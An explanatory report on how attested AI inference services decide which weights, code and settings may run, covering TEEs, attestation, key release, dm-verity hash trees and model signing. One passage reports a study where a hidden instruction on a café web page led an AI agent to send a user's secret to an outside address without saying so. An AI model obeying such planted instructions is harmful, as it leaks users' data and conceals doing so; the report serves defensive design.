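# Deciding which model weights, inference code and configurations an attested AI service may run

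## What an attested AI service is, and who has to approve what it runs

An attested AI service runs an AI model on machines that can prove to outsiders which software they started with. Companies build such services when one organisation owns the model, another owns the machines and a third supplies the data, and none of them wants to rely on the others' good behaviour. The proof comes from the hardware and shows only what is running, not whether it deserves trust. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), code and settings the machines may use.

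All this is needed because ordinary encryption does not protect data while it is being processed. Companies have for years encrypted data on disks and on the network, but a prompt sits unencrypted in memory as soon as a model processes it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The weights are exposed too, because running a language model consists largely of multiplying numbers derived from the prompt by the weights, and the processor needs the real values of both. On an ordinary server, an administrator with enough privileges can therefore read prompts, answers and weights from memory. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would solve this problem, but Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic (which develops the Claude models) judged it too immature for AI models at their present scale in *Confidential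 Inference Systems* (2025).

### The hardware and its signed report

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose memory the machine's owner and administrators cannot read. The processor typically encrypts that memory with keys that the operating system outside the TEE never holds. It also disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces inside the TEE, because an administrator could use them to follow the computation.

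Some TEEs hold a single program, but AI services often use a confidential VM, which is a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) run as a TEE. Large models also need GPUs, which are separate chips, so the protection has to extend to them. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe one current arrangement in which Intel's TDX technology shields the virtual machine, and a matching mode on NVIDIA's chips encrypts traffic between the processor and GPUs and among the GPUs. They found that a well-configured service loses about 1 to 3 per cent of its throughput this way, while unmodified serving software can lose 30 to 40 per cent. Both work for a vendor of such systems, and they measured the lost throughput but did not test whether the isolation works.

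Isolation alone is of little use to remote users, who cannot see whether a machine contains a TEE, let alone what is in it. Checking this requires measurement. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or settings, which is a short, fixed-length string that changes if even one byte of the input changes. Nobody can feasibly construct a different input with the same hash. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, explains how measurements build up while a machine starts. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before running it. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application. Each stage is recorded before it gains control, so a stage that has been tampered with cannot erase the record of itself.

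An attestation is a statement of these measurements for a remote party. The hardware signs it with a private key, and the remote party checks the signature against certificates that lead back to the chip's manufacturer. Everyone involved must therefore still trust the manufacturer, even if they don't trust each other.

After checking the signature, the remote party knows the hashes are authentic but still has to decide whether to accept them. It compares them with reference values, which are measurements it has decided in advance to accept. Birkholz and colleagues allow looser comparisons than strict equality, so a rule could accept any firmware from a certain version upward. If the comparison succeeds, a service called a key broker can give the TEE a decryption key, a step known as key release. The broker may check the attestation itself or send it to a separate verifier and act on the result.

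### A lab, a cloud company and a hospital

Suppose a lab has trained a language model with 70 billion weights. The lab stores each weight in two bytes, so the model fills 140 GB. It runs the model on a cloud company's machines, and a hospital sends the model patient records to have letters and summaries drafted. The lab is the model owner, the cloud company is the operator, and the hospital is the data owner.

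The weights fit on one GPU of the kind Asad and Grunseid tested, which has 183 GB of usable memory, with some room to spare. They measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted link, so copying the weights across it would take about 14 seconds.

Companies have begun to introduce or test arrangements of this kind. The Chinese outlet 界面新闻 reported in October (*英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026) that NVIDIA had introduced a product that lets developers of frontier models run them on other companies' servers while protecting both the model and the data. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has added confidential computing to a service it sells to businesses. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

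The lab wants to keep the weights and the model's architecture secret from the cloud company and the hospital. A competitor who copied the 140 GB of weights would have the product of the whole training effort, and the lab could not undo the theft. The hospital wants to keep its records, its questions and the model's answers secret from the cloud company and the lab.

The cloud company, by contrast, has few secrets of its own in this exchange. Mostly it wants to be able to assure the other two parties that it cannot see theirs. But it is also hosting a sealed program that it did not write, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* warns that this program might contain malicious code aimed at the host.

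These are roles, and one organisation can fill two of them. A company that adapts somebody else's model with its own data may become the owner of the adapted model. If the hospital ran everything on its own machines, it would be both operator and data owner, and the lab would have to protect its weights from its own customer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* starts from a case like this, in which sensitive records never leave the customer's machines and the model provider wants only an approved serving application to be able to use the weights.

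### How the lab's key reaches the machine

Before uploading anything, the lab encrypts the weights. The cloud company can then store the encrypted files and copy them as often as it likes without learning what they contain. What remains is to get the decryption key into the TEE across a network that the cloud company controls. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for this:

1. A key service outside the TEE holds the decryption key. In the example the lab runs this service.
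2. The TEE opens a secure connection to the key service. The traffic passes through ordinary programs on the cloud company's host, since the TEE has no other route to the outside.
3. The TEE sends its signed attestation, which includes a fresh public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with that public key, but only the holder of the matching private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt it.
4. The key service checks the attestation, encrypts the weights key with the fresh public key, and sends it back.

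The TEE decrypts the reply, and with the weights key it decrypts the model inside its own protected memory.

Many systems add a layer called envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, held by the key service, encrypts the first. The TEE sends the encrypted weights key with its request, and the service decrypts it and returns it re-encrypted with the fresh public key, as before.

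The signed attestation includes the public key, which protects against two attacks by the cloud company. If the company intercepts the third message and substitutes its own public key, the signature no longer matches and the service refuses. If it records a genuine attestation and sends it again a week later, the reply can be decrypted only with the original TEE's private key, which the company never had.

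Newer designs deal with replay more directly. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the exchange in Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the confidential computing company OPAQUE. The TEE requests a single-use challenge from the key broker, and the attestation binds that challenge to the measurement of the running software and the key for the reply. The broker can then check that the attestation belongs to this launch and not an earlier one. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite is a weaker check because it tests the protocol's logic on artificial certificates and skips the GPU's cryptography.

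None of this helps if an attacker has extracted the attestation key from a chip. The attacker can then sign any measurement, and the broker, as Help Net Security notes, cannot tell from the signature. Physical attacks of this sort have been documented. Anthropic acknowledged a related gap in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a sketch of early research. It said it would for the time being rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, because the features for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established.

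### How the hospital's data reaches it

The exchange so far protects the lab. The hospital needs a similar check of its own. Its client (the program that sends the records) requests an attestation from the TEE and compares the measurements with the hospital's reference values. If they match, the client encrypts the records with the public key from the attestation, so that only the TEE can decrypt them. The answers come back encrypted too. A reseller in the middle can pass the encrypted records along but cannot read them. Miller describes how an outsider might obtain the reference values. The provider publishes its source code with fingerprints of the built software, and the attestation should match those fingerprints.

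Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a variant with a key service. The client encrypts the data under a key that the service lets only an approved TEE use. The service's policy then specifies which TEEs the hospital approves, and the client has no attestation to examine.

In a simpler set-up without any of this, the client opens an ordinary encrypted connection to the cloud company's front end, which decrypts the records and forwards them to the TEE. The weights remain as safe as before, but the operator can now read the patient data. The two set-ups may look identical to the hospital, because the connection is encrypted in both.

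Releasing the weights key and releasing user data are therefore separate decisions, even when one TEE receives both. Birkholz and colleagues list them as separate use cases, one for a protected machine-learning model and one for confidential data such as health records. The lab decides whether to release the weights key, typically when a TEE starts up, and wants to know whether the software could leak the weights. The hospital decides whether to send its records each time its client sets up a connection, and wants to know whether the software could leak them. Suppose the serving code writes every prompt to a file that the lab's engineers can read. The lab may have no objection, or may even have asked for the file, so its key service releases the weights key. All the cryptography works as designed, but the lab's engineers can read the hospital's records. Code can also protect the records but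 have a bug that leaks the weights.

So the lab's release of its key is poor evidence for the hospital, unless the hospital is willing to trust the lab. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise note that a data owner who cannot audit the software to verify how it handles the data may still get confidentiality, but has to take the model owner's word for it.

The hospital may also have more machines to check than the lab does. In Anthropic's sketch, the weights appear unencrypted only in the trusted program that loads them and drives the AI chip. The user's text appears unencrypted both there and on a second server, which splits the prompt into tokens (the word fragments that a model works on) and handles most of the logic of a request. An attestation of the machine running the trusted program would therefore be enough for the lab, but the hospital would also need one for the second server.

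### What remains for people to decide

Both exchanges depend on a comparison with approved values, which the cryptography does not supply. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. In their architecture, an "owner", typically an administrator, makes that choice by writing a policy. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that the decision whether to trust an environment ultimately rests with the key server, which in practice means with whoever configures it.

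A TEE produces a valid attestation even if the software it runs is badly written, so the hardware will not detect a bad choice of what to run. NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the things its architecture does not cover. If the lab approves a version of the serving code that has a vulnerability, the key service will release the key to that version every time.

Approval also has to reach beyond what the machine measures at boot. The 140 GB of weights usually arrive afterwards, and then their hash gets into the attestation only if software already measured puts it there, as in the design that *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes. For the example, the approved list has to settle at least the following, and the three parties may well disagree about the answers:

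- Which weights may run. A lab keeps many versions of a model, and an outdated or altered one would load and answer just as smoothly.
- Which serving code may load them, including the libraries and drivers underneath.
- Which settings the code may start with. The same program can behave quite differently depending on its launch options and on how it picks each word of an answer.
- What the service may log, and who gets to read it. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak customers' data.
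- Which additions the service may load while it runs. An adapter, a small file of extra weights, changes the behaviour of the base model, and the hospital may want the model to consult a collection of its own documents.
- Which safeguards have to run alongside the model. Anthropic raises the possibility that the trusted program could refuse to run the model without a signature from a safety classifier, a second model that screens for misuse.

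## How an attestation made at boot can cover files loaded later

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the measurement an AMD processor signs covers the virtual machine's initial image. The serving code usually reads the lab's 140 GB of weights from a disk later. The processor therefore does not measure them, as Tinfoil acknowledges in *Backend infrastructure*, the documentation for its private inference service. Settings files and adapters are often loaded the same way.

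That disk belongs to the cloud company. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that data on a disk lies outside the TEE's protection and needs its own encryption and integrity checks. Without them, the cloud company can swap a file before the serving code opens it, and the boot measurement stays the same.

Suppose the hospital's service has a settings file with the line `log_prompts=0`. Someone at the cloud company changes the 0 to a 1, so that the service writes every patient record to a log that the company can read. Whether anyone notices depends on whether the designers built the file into the measured image, put only its hash there, had the machine record the hash as the file loads, or left the file out altogether.

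### Building the file into the image

NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes this approach for serving software. The image contains the inference server, the GPU libraries, the startup logic and little else. A change to the kernel, the drivers, the server or any setting that matters for key release changes the measurements.

If the settings file is in the image, the changed byte produces a measurement that matches no reference value. The checker can't tell from the measurement which file caused the mismatch, but it can reject the measurement without knowing. The machine may start, but the key broker withholds the weights key and the hospital's client sends no records.

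A legitimate change takes more work, because the lab has to build a new image, calculate its measurements and approve them before the new version can receive keys. NVIDIA also allows encrypted weights inside the image, but then correcting one line of the settings requires building a new image of more than 140 GB.

Even for a file in the image, the processor may not have hashed every byte directly. In dstack, a system for running packaged programs in confidential VMs on Intel hardware, the kernel command line (a short text of startup options) includes a hash of the main system disk, according to zkSecurity (2025), a firm that audited dstack. Measured startup code checks the disk against that hash. The measurement therefore covers the disk only through the hash and the code that checks it, and designers can cover a single file the same way.

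### Putting only the hash in the measured part

Tinfoil does this with its settings file. The kernel command line contains the file's SHA-256 hash, and the startup code checks the file on disk against it. In the example, the cloud company now has three ways to get its changed byte accepted, and all of them fail:

1. It changes only the file. The startup code calculates a different hash and refuses to continue. The lab and the hospital see a service that does not start.
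2. It changes the file and puts the new hash in the command line. The startup code finds a match and continues, but the measurement of the command line has changed, so the key broker withholds the key.
3. It also replaces the startup code with a version that skips the comparison. Now the measurement of the code has changed, and the broker again refuses.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) reports a small experiment with the last two moves. In one boot the program had been altered but still reported its old identity, and in another the boot parameters were different. The checker rejected both, and neither machine received keys or user inputs. Three unmodified boots passed under an experimental policy, but a stricter policy rejected all six attestations it was applied to because of the state of the platform's trusted components. The experiment supports matching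 software measurements, but it does not show that the same machine would satisfy a production policy.

With this method, the checker receives measurements of the command line and of the code that is supposed to compare the settings file with the expected hash. The checker doesn't observe the file being loaded, so somebody has to read that code before approving it to make sure it makes the comparison.

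When the lab changes the file itself, it needs a new hash, command line and reference value, but it can keep the same system image. Tinfoil automates this with a workflow that calculates the expected measurements for each release and publishes them in a transparency log. Tinfoil's settings file also contains the root hash of the weights, a short hash that commits to every block of them. The command line therefore fixes the settings file, which fixes the weights. A Linux feature called dm-verity checks each block as the machine reads it, so it may not detect a damaged block until after startup.

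Intel's TDX offers another place for the hash. The Linux kernel documentation (2025) lists MRCONFIGID, a 48-byte field that stays fixed after launch and can identify a configuration. Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026), from the company behind dstack, recommends it as simpler to check than a log of runtime events. But the software that sets the field runs on the operator's host, so the field alone shows only a value the operator chose. It becomes useful because dstack's measured setup code hashes the application's settings and stops if the result doesn't match the field. The code skips this comparison when the field is all zeros, so anyone checking the attestation has to require the exact value they expect.

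### Recording the hash as the file loads

The third method uses a runtime register, a small store in the TEE that software can add to but cannot overwrite. When the machine loads a file x, measured code updates the register R:

R_new = H(R_old || H(x))

Here H is a hash function and || joins two values end to end. Suppose the register starts at R₀ and the machine loads the settings file s and then the weights w. The register becomes R₁ = H(R₀ || H(s)), then R₂ = H(R₁ || H(w)). Changing one byte of s changes H(s), and therefore R₁ and R₂. Loading w before s also changes the final value. A malicious program cannot return the register to the approved value, because it would have to find an input that hashes to that value.

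TDX has four of these registers. In dstack, the first three describe the boot process and the fourth, RTMR3, describes the application. Phala gives the same formula for RTMR3, with SHA-384 as the hash function.

A checker can't learn much from the final register value alone, so the machine also sends an event log listing what it added to the register and in what order. The checker recomputes the value from the log and compares it with the one in the signed attestation. The log doesn't need its own signature because an altered log would produce a value that doesn't match.

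Recording a file's hash in a register does not stop the file from loading. In the example, the machine reads the altered settings, adds their hash to the register and starts logging prompts as instructed. The broker catches this only if the hash was in the register before the machine asked for the key and the approved list includes a rule for that register. dstack meets the first condition by recording the hash of the application's settings before it requests keys. If a file loads an hour later, the lab's key is already in the machine, and the lab learns of the file only from a new attestation. The hospital may notice sooner, because its client checks each time it sets up a connection.

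The lab can make a legitimate change by adding the new hash to the approved list, without a new image or command line. This suits files that change often, such as adapters.

Some designs put the hash directly into a signed statement. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the machine hashes the base model and its adapter once at startup and refers to that hash in the attestation of every later answer. This avoids rehashing the weights for each request, but the hash only describes the weights at startup. The checker relies on the TEE to keep them unchanged afterwards.

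Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files when programs use them. *PDRIMA* (2025) lists IMA's four functions as collecting hashes, storing them, appraising them against trusted values and attesting to the log. Collecting and storing hashes gives the checker a record, while appraisal lets the machine reject a wrong file immediately.

Runtime records have several weaknesses:

- The guest operating system usually makes them. *PS-UIE* (2026) notes that the results become untrustworthy if an attacker takes over that system. The attacker cannot erase earlier entries, but can leave out new ones or record an approved hash while loading something else.
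- The code has to hash the same bytes that it uses. If it reads the file twice, the cloud company's disk can supply the approved version for hashing and the altered one for loading.
- The log and the register can be briefly out of step. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, Linux writes to the log first, so the log may contain extra events but never lacks one. A checker that demands an exact match will sometimes reject an honest machine.
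- Checkers need to know where to look. *TPMSpy* (2026), which traced such registers on Linux machines, found later measurements in two files separate from the platform's own log. It also found an undocumented measurement in older versions of a bootloader.
- Not all hardware has these registers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) finds equivalents on Arm's design but none on AMD's SEV-SNP, where designers need a software substitute.

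### Files that nothing covers

If no method covers the settings file, the altered machine produces the same measurements as an unaltered one. The lab therefore releases its key, and the hospital sends its records, which the machine writes to its log.

zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* found real gaps of this kind. The application's settings could name a program by a movable tag such as "latest". Anyone with access to the store of programs could replace what lay behind the tag, and the next boot would run the new program while the hash of the settings stayed the same. Phala agreed to require fixed hashes for production use. The auditors also found two configuration files missing from the register, one of which contains the addresses of the key service and the program store. They rated this as low severity, and Phala replied with documentation arguing that measuring the files was unnecessary.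 An address can indeed be harmless if the machine verifies whoever answers there, but a designer has to show this for each omitted file.

In another case, a demonstration key service released the same keys whatever settings the machine had loaded. The hash of the settings was in the register, so the hardware signed an accurate record of any change, but the key service had no rule that checked it. A malicious operator could therefore add a startup script that ran with full privileges inside the TEE and leaked the keys.

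Designers also leave some things out of the measurement on purpose. Tinfoil excludes customers' writable disks because they hold data rather than code. It encrypts the disks and protects their integrity, but an operator can still restore an older copy. If the hospital kept its treatment guidelines on such a disk, the model could answer from last year's version.

### Measuring a running program with EnclaveX

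A confidential VM may run several programs, and more than one of them may be able to read a key released to the whole machine. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a system many companies use to manage programs across machines, can open a session with full privileges inside a confidential VM. EnclaveX therefore releases keys to a particular application.

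The measurements taken at boot include a custom kernel module. The module has the GPUs attested, and the machine sends the reports for itself and the GPUs to a key broker that runs in its own TEE. If the reports satisfy the user's policy, the broker issues a signing key to the module. The module then hashes the running machine-learning application, signs the hash and sends it to the broker, which checks it against the policy before releasing the decryption keys. The method does not need a runtime register because the processor's attestation covers the module, whose signature covers the application. The module also turns off memory dumps, which the administrator could otherwise use to copy the keys.

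The tests mostly measured speed. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H200 GPU, EnclaveX was no slower than an ordinary confidential VM, unsurprisingly, since it does nothing during inference. Over 100 runs, Schambach and colleagues found that attesting the machine and GPU took an average of 1.1611 seconds, and attesting the application added 0.0147 seconds. The standard deviation of the second figure was 0.1508 seconds, about ten times the average, so the exact overhead is uncertain.

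The application in the attestation test did nothing except return 0. The researchers installed the signing key by hand, and skipped the check of Intel's signature because their machine was a pre-production model. They also ignored GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognise. They report no trial in which someone altered the application or tried to steal the keys as an administrator. The results show that the extra step probably adds little overhead, but they do not show that it stops the attack it was designed for.

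### Which parts need covering

To protect confidentiality, NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can access unencrypted weights, prompts, responses, intermediate results or request metadata to be inside the attested boundary. But a component without that access can still do damage. For example, the wrong tokenizer vocabulary file would garble the hospital's letters without disclosing their contents.

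A broader test is to ask of each part whether a changed version could expose weights or prompts, or change the answers. If so, something has to cover it. For the hospital's service, the test gives these results:

| Part | Could a changed version expose weights or prompts? | Could it change the answers? | Suitable coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel and startup code | Both | Yes | Boot measurement |
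| Serving code, libraries and GPU driver | Both | Yes | Measured image |
| GPU firmware | Both | Yes | The GPU's own attestation, checked by startup code |
| Program that decrypts the hospital's connection | Prompts | Yes | Measured image |
| Settings file | Prompts, by turning on logging | Yes | Hash in the boot command line |
| Weights and tokenizer vocabulary | Prompts, if the model can call outside services | Yes | Hashes in the settings file |
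| Adapter | Prompts, if the model can call outside services | Yes | Hash in the settings file or a runtime register |
| Disk with the encrypted weights | No | No, if measured code checks the weights | None |
| Hypervisor and network relay | No, while the isolation holds | No | None |
| Billing system that receives only token counts | No | No | None |

The last three can still stop the service, and the relay can see when the hospital connects. NVIDIA includes request metadata, which is a reason to examine billing too. Tinfoil sends its billing system token counts, times and account keys, but no text. The code that assembles those records is part of the measured software, so a changed billing system cannot receive more than that code sends.

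The test works less well for text that the model fetches while it runs. Shiina and colleagues asked an AI agent to keep a secret, and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside address, and the agent obeyed without mentioning it. Nobody could have approved the hash of that page in advance. Their system relies on measured code at the point where data leaves. Before this code releases any data, it must record the content, recipient and reason for the disclosure in a log that the user can inspect.

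## Giving a large set of weight files one checkable identity

A settings file is small enough that a machine can hash it in an instant and compare the result. The lab's weights fill 140 GB, and the model also needs several smaller files. To put them all on the approved list, the lab has to reduce them to one short value. The machine then has to check what it reads against that value while it loads the model from a disk the cloud company controls.

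### From one file hash to a manifest

Suppose the lab stores the weights in 28 files of 5 GB each. It could join the files end to end and compute a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of the result. But anyone checking the hash would have to read all 140 GB in sequence before learning whether something was wrong, and a mismatch wouldn't show which file was at fault. The hash also wouldn't cover the file names or the boundaries between files.

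Publishers of large models tend to hash each file separately and collect the results in a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list pairing each file's path with its hash. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends separate hashes for all but small models. A computer can then hash several files at once, and a checker that needs only some of the files can skip the others. The publisher can also put the manifest into a fixed order and layout and hash it to get a single root hash for the whole model.

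The lab and the checker have to build their manifests with the same options, because otherwise they may get different manifests from identical files. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, offers a tool that builds manifests, and Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* lists the options. By default the tool hashes whole files, but it can hash them in 1 GB pieces, which would give the lab 140 hashes for its weights instead of 28. It supports three hash functions. It skips files used by the version-control system Git, and users can name others to skip. The lab should skip only files that the model never reads, since anyone can change a skipped file unnoticed.

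A manifest works well for checking a finished download. It is less convenient for a machine loading a model, because the machine has to hash a whole 5 GB file before relying on any part of it.

### A tree of hashes for 140 GB

A Merkle tree applies the same idea to much smaller pieces. A program hashes every small block of the data, groups the hashes into blocks, hashes those, and repeats until one hash is left. This is how dm-verity hashes a whole disk image.

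In a common set-up, the data blocks and the hash blocks are both 4,096 bytes (4 KB) long. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so one hash block has room for 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes. For the lab's 140 GB this gives four levels above the data:

| Level | Contents | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The weights | 34,179,688 |
| 1 | Hashes of the data blocks | 267,029 |
| 2 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks | 2,087 |
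| 3 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks | 17 |
| 4 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks | 1 |

The root hash is the hash of the single block on level 4. The four levels together contain 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 GB, which adds roughly 0.8 per cent to the size of the weights. A tree that joined hashes in pairs, as textbook examples do, would need 26 levels for the same data.

To check one block of weights, the machine hashes it and compares the result with the entry on level 1. It then hashes the level 1 block containing that entry and compares the result with the entry on level 2, and so on up to the root hash. It hashes five blocks, or 20 KB, instead of 140 GB. To hide a change to one weight, the cloud company would have to change the matching hash on level 1, a hash on each level above it, and the root hash. It can't change the root hash undetected because the boot measurement covers it.

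### Checking every read

The program that loads the weights needs no changes. It reads part of a file as usual, and the kernel fetches the blocks and checks them against the hash tree. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity*, a read fails if the kernel cannot verify the hashes all the way up to the root, so the serving code gets an error instead of the altered weights.

The method is well established for operating systems. Android has used dm-verity to check its system partition since 2013 (Tinfoil, 2026). Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a similar approach to models in the company's service for running AI requests from its devices. Apple protects the model files with the same integrity mechanism as the code, which it also uses for the signed system disk on its other devices.

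Checking all the files once before loading them is simpler, but the machine then reads them twice, and the cloud company's disk can return different data each time. It could return genuine weights at 9:00, when the machine compares them with a signed manifest, and altered ones at 9:05, when the serving code loads them. Because dm-verity checks each block when it is read from disk, it would reject the altered blocks at 9:05.

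CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it into memory. This is good advice when the disk is unreliable or an outsider might have tampered with it. But the disk's owner could still change the files between the last check and loading, so the second check only shortens the time available to do so. The machine could prevent this without dm-verity by copying all 140 GB into protected memory, checking the copy and loading from there, but it would need 140 GB of spare memory.

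Approving the dm-verity root hash alone is not enough, because dm-verity has options that weaken it. One makes the kernel log corrupted blocks but still return them. Another makes it check each data block only the first time it reads the block, which, according to the Linux kernel documentation, detects tampering that happened beforehand but not tampering while the machine runs. Whoever approves the system therefore also has to look at how the measured startup code enables dm-verity. Dm-verity checks only data read from the disk, so once the weights are in the machine's memory or on the GPU, their integrity depends on the hardware isolation.

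Linux can also build a separate tree for each file, using a feature described in the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*. The feature makes a file read-only and verifies all later reads of it. This would suit a lab that often replaces one file out of many. The lab would still need a manifest specifying which files belong to the model, because the per-file trees don't show whether a file is missing.

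### Packaging a model with Modelwrap

Tinfoil, whose settings file contains a root hash of the weights, has published the tool that calculates it. The tool is called Modelwrap, and Tinfoil explained it in a post in February 2026 that it updated in June. The process has four steps:

1. Modelwrap downloads a model from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The user specifies an exact revision by its commit hash, so a later change to the model's page has no effect. Modelwrap checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums.
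2. It arranges the files in a standard layout and writes them into a read-only disk image.
3. It builds the hash tree over the image and outputs the root hash.
4. When the machine boots, dm-verity receives the root hash through the kernel command line, which the processor's measurement covers.

The post puts the root hash directly on the command line, while Tinfoil's instructions for customers, *Model weights*, put it in the settings file. The boot measurement covers the hash in both cases.

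Tinfoil chose to keep the weights separate from the system image so that it could combine one image, containing the operating system and serving infrastructure, with many different models.

The company reported these packaging times:

| Model | Size | Time to build the package |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

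The rate for the two larger models works out to about 0.7 GB per second, so the lab's 140 GB would take a little over three minutes. The lab would have to do this once for each version.

Users would notice the slowdown from verification during loading. Tinfoil found that loading took about 80 per cent longer with verification, on a fast solid-state disk with none of the files already in memory. Loading normally happens only when the server starts, and answering requests afterwards is as fast as before. Tinfoil expected Linux 6.19 to reduce the delay somewhat, saying that it speeds up verified reads by roughly 35 per cent.

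Tinfoil made all of these measurements on its own tool. Its figure of 0.8 per cent for extra storage agrees with the calculation above and hardly depends on the hardware. The loading figure does depend on the hardware, and the relative overhead is probably smaller on a slower disk because the processor can calculate hashes while it waits for data.

An outsider can check a published model by repeating the packaging and comparing the root hash, provided that the tool produces exactly the same image each time. A new version of the program that writes the disk image could arrange the same files differently, so Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026, documentation for a July version) runs the packaging inside a container with fixed versions of every program. It also sets the hash function and block sizes explicitly. A machine opening the package takes these parameters from attested information and ignores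 the header on the disk, which the cloud company could have edited.

When weights are private, only the lab and those it gives access can recompute the hash. A later section covers what users can learn from the hash of weights they cannot see.

### What a signature adds to a hash

A root hash identifies a set of bytes but not their source. An engineer at the cloud company who receives one by email can't tell from the hash alone whether it belongs to the lab's model or to a tampered copy. A digital signature links the hash to a key, and so to whoever controls that key. CoSAI describes the result as a claim by an identity. The recipient decides whether to trust that identity, then checks that the signature is valid.

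*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for such signatures. An OMS signature is a separate file that contains a manifest of the model's files and one signature over the whole list, so publishers don't have to change the files or their formats. The list can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. Publishers can sign with company certificates, self-signed certificates, bare keys or Sigstore.

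Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes a tool that handles this format. To sign with Sigstore, someone at the lab logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a short-lived certificate for that identity. The tool signs the manifest and records the event in a public transparency log. The lab then has no long-lived signing key that could be stolen, and it can watch the log for signatures it did not make, though it would discover them only after they were made. A lab that wants to keep unreleased models out of a public log can use an ordinary key or run its own instance of Sigstore.

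To verify the model, the recipient tells the tool which identity to expect. The tool checks the signature, hashes the files again, and compares the results with the signed list.

The value of a signature depends partly on when the model is signed. CoSAI wants publishers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing just before publication. In an experiment, Kaggle, Google's website for sharing models and data, automatically signed models as people uploaded them, using the uploader's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) argues that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from a company or a fake account. This helps, but such a signature can show only that someone with access to the account uploaded the files, not whether they were changed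 earlier.

CoSAI acknowledges that signing a model does not alone guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher could also sign a statement about test results, but the recipient would still have to trust the publisher's tests.

The approved list can contain a root hash, so that the machine accepts only one exact package, or it can accept anything the lab has signed. dm-verity makes either rule practical, since it can also check a signature on the root hash against keys that the kernel trusts. Accepting any signed package lets the lab release a new version without changing the list, but it also lets the cloud company load an old version with a fault that the lab has since fixed, because the old signature is still valid. It is more cautious to check the signature when deciding whether to add a hash to the list, and to have the machine accept only that exact hash.

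Model signing is in use, but the tools are still new. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, and its example is a 131 GB version of Llama 3.1, about the size of the lab's model. NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from the same service that supplies the model. A careful checker would store the certificate in advance, because an attacker who took over the service could replace both the model and the certificate.

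Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of its tool. Sigstore released version 1.1.1 in October 2025 and still labelled it alpha software, although its documentation calls the hashing interface stable. Red Hat, a Linux and cloud software vendor, has its own build, which Red Hat's *Model Transparency* presents as a technology preview. PyPI (2026), the Python package index, dates version 1.0.1 of that build to 27 April 2026. Both projects say they plan to support signed information about the model itself, such as a description of its properties, but for now their signatures mainly establish who signed which files.

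### When two packages contain the same model

Comparing hashes can show whether two packages contain the same bytes, but the hospital wants to know whether the model will answer the way it did when the hospital tested it.

Suppose the lab makes a quantised copy, which stores each weight in one byte instead of two. The copy takes up 70 GB and needs less memory, but the rounding changes many of the weights and may change some of the answers. Tinfoil mentions silent quantisation as one reason customers can't be sure which model a provider is running. The copy has a new hash, and nobody can tell from the two hashes whether it came from the approved model. CoSAI recommends a new signature for every quantised, retrained or fine-tuned copy. It also describes chains of signatures that record which model each copy came from, though anyone who relies on a chain has to trust whoever signed each step.

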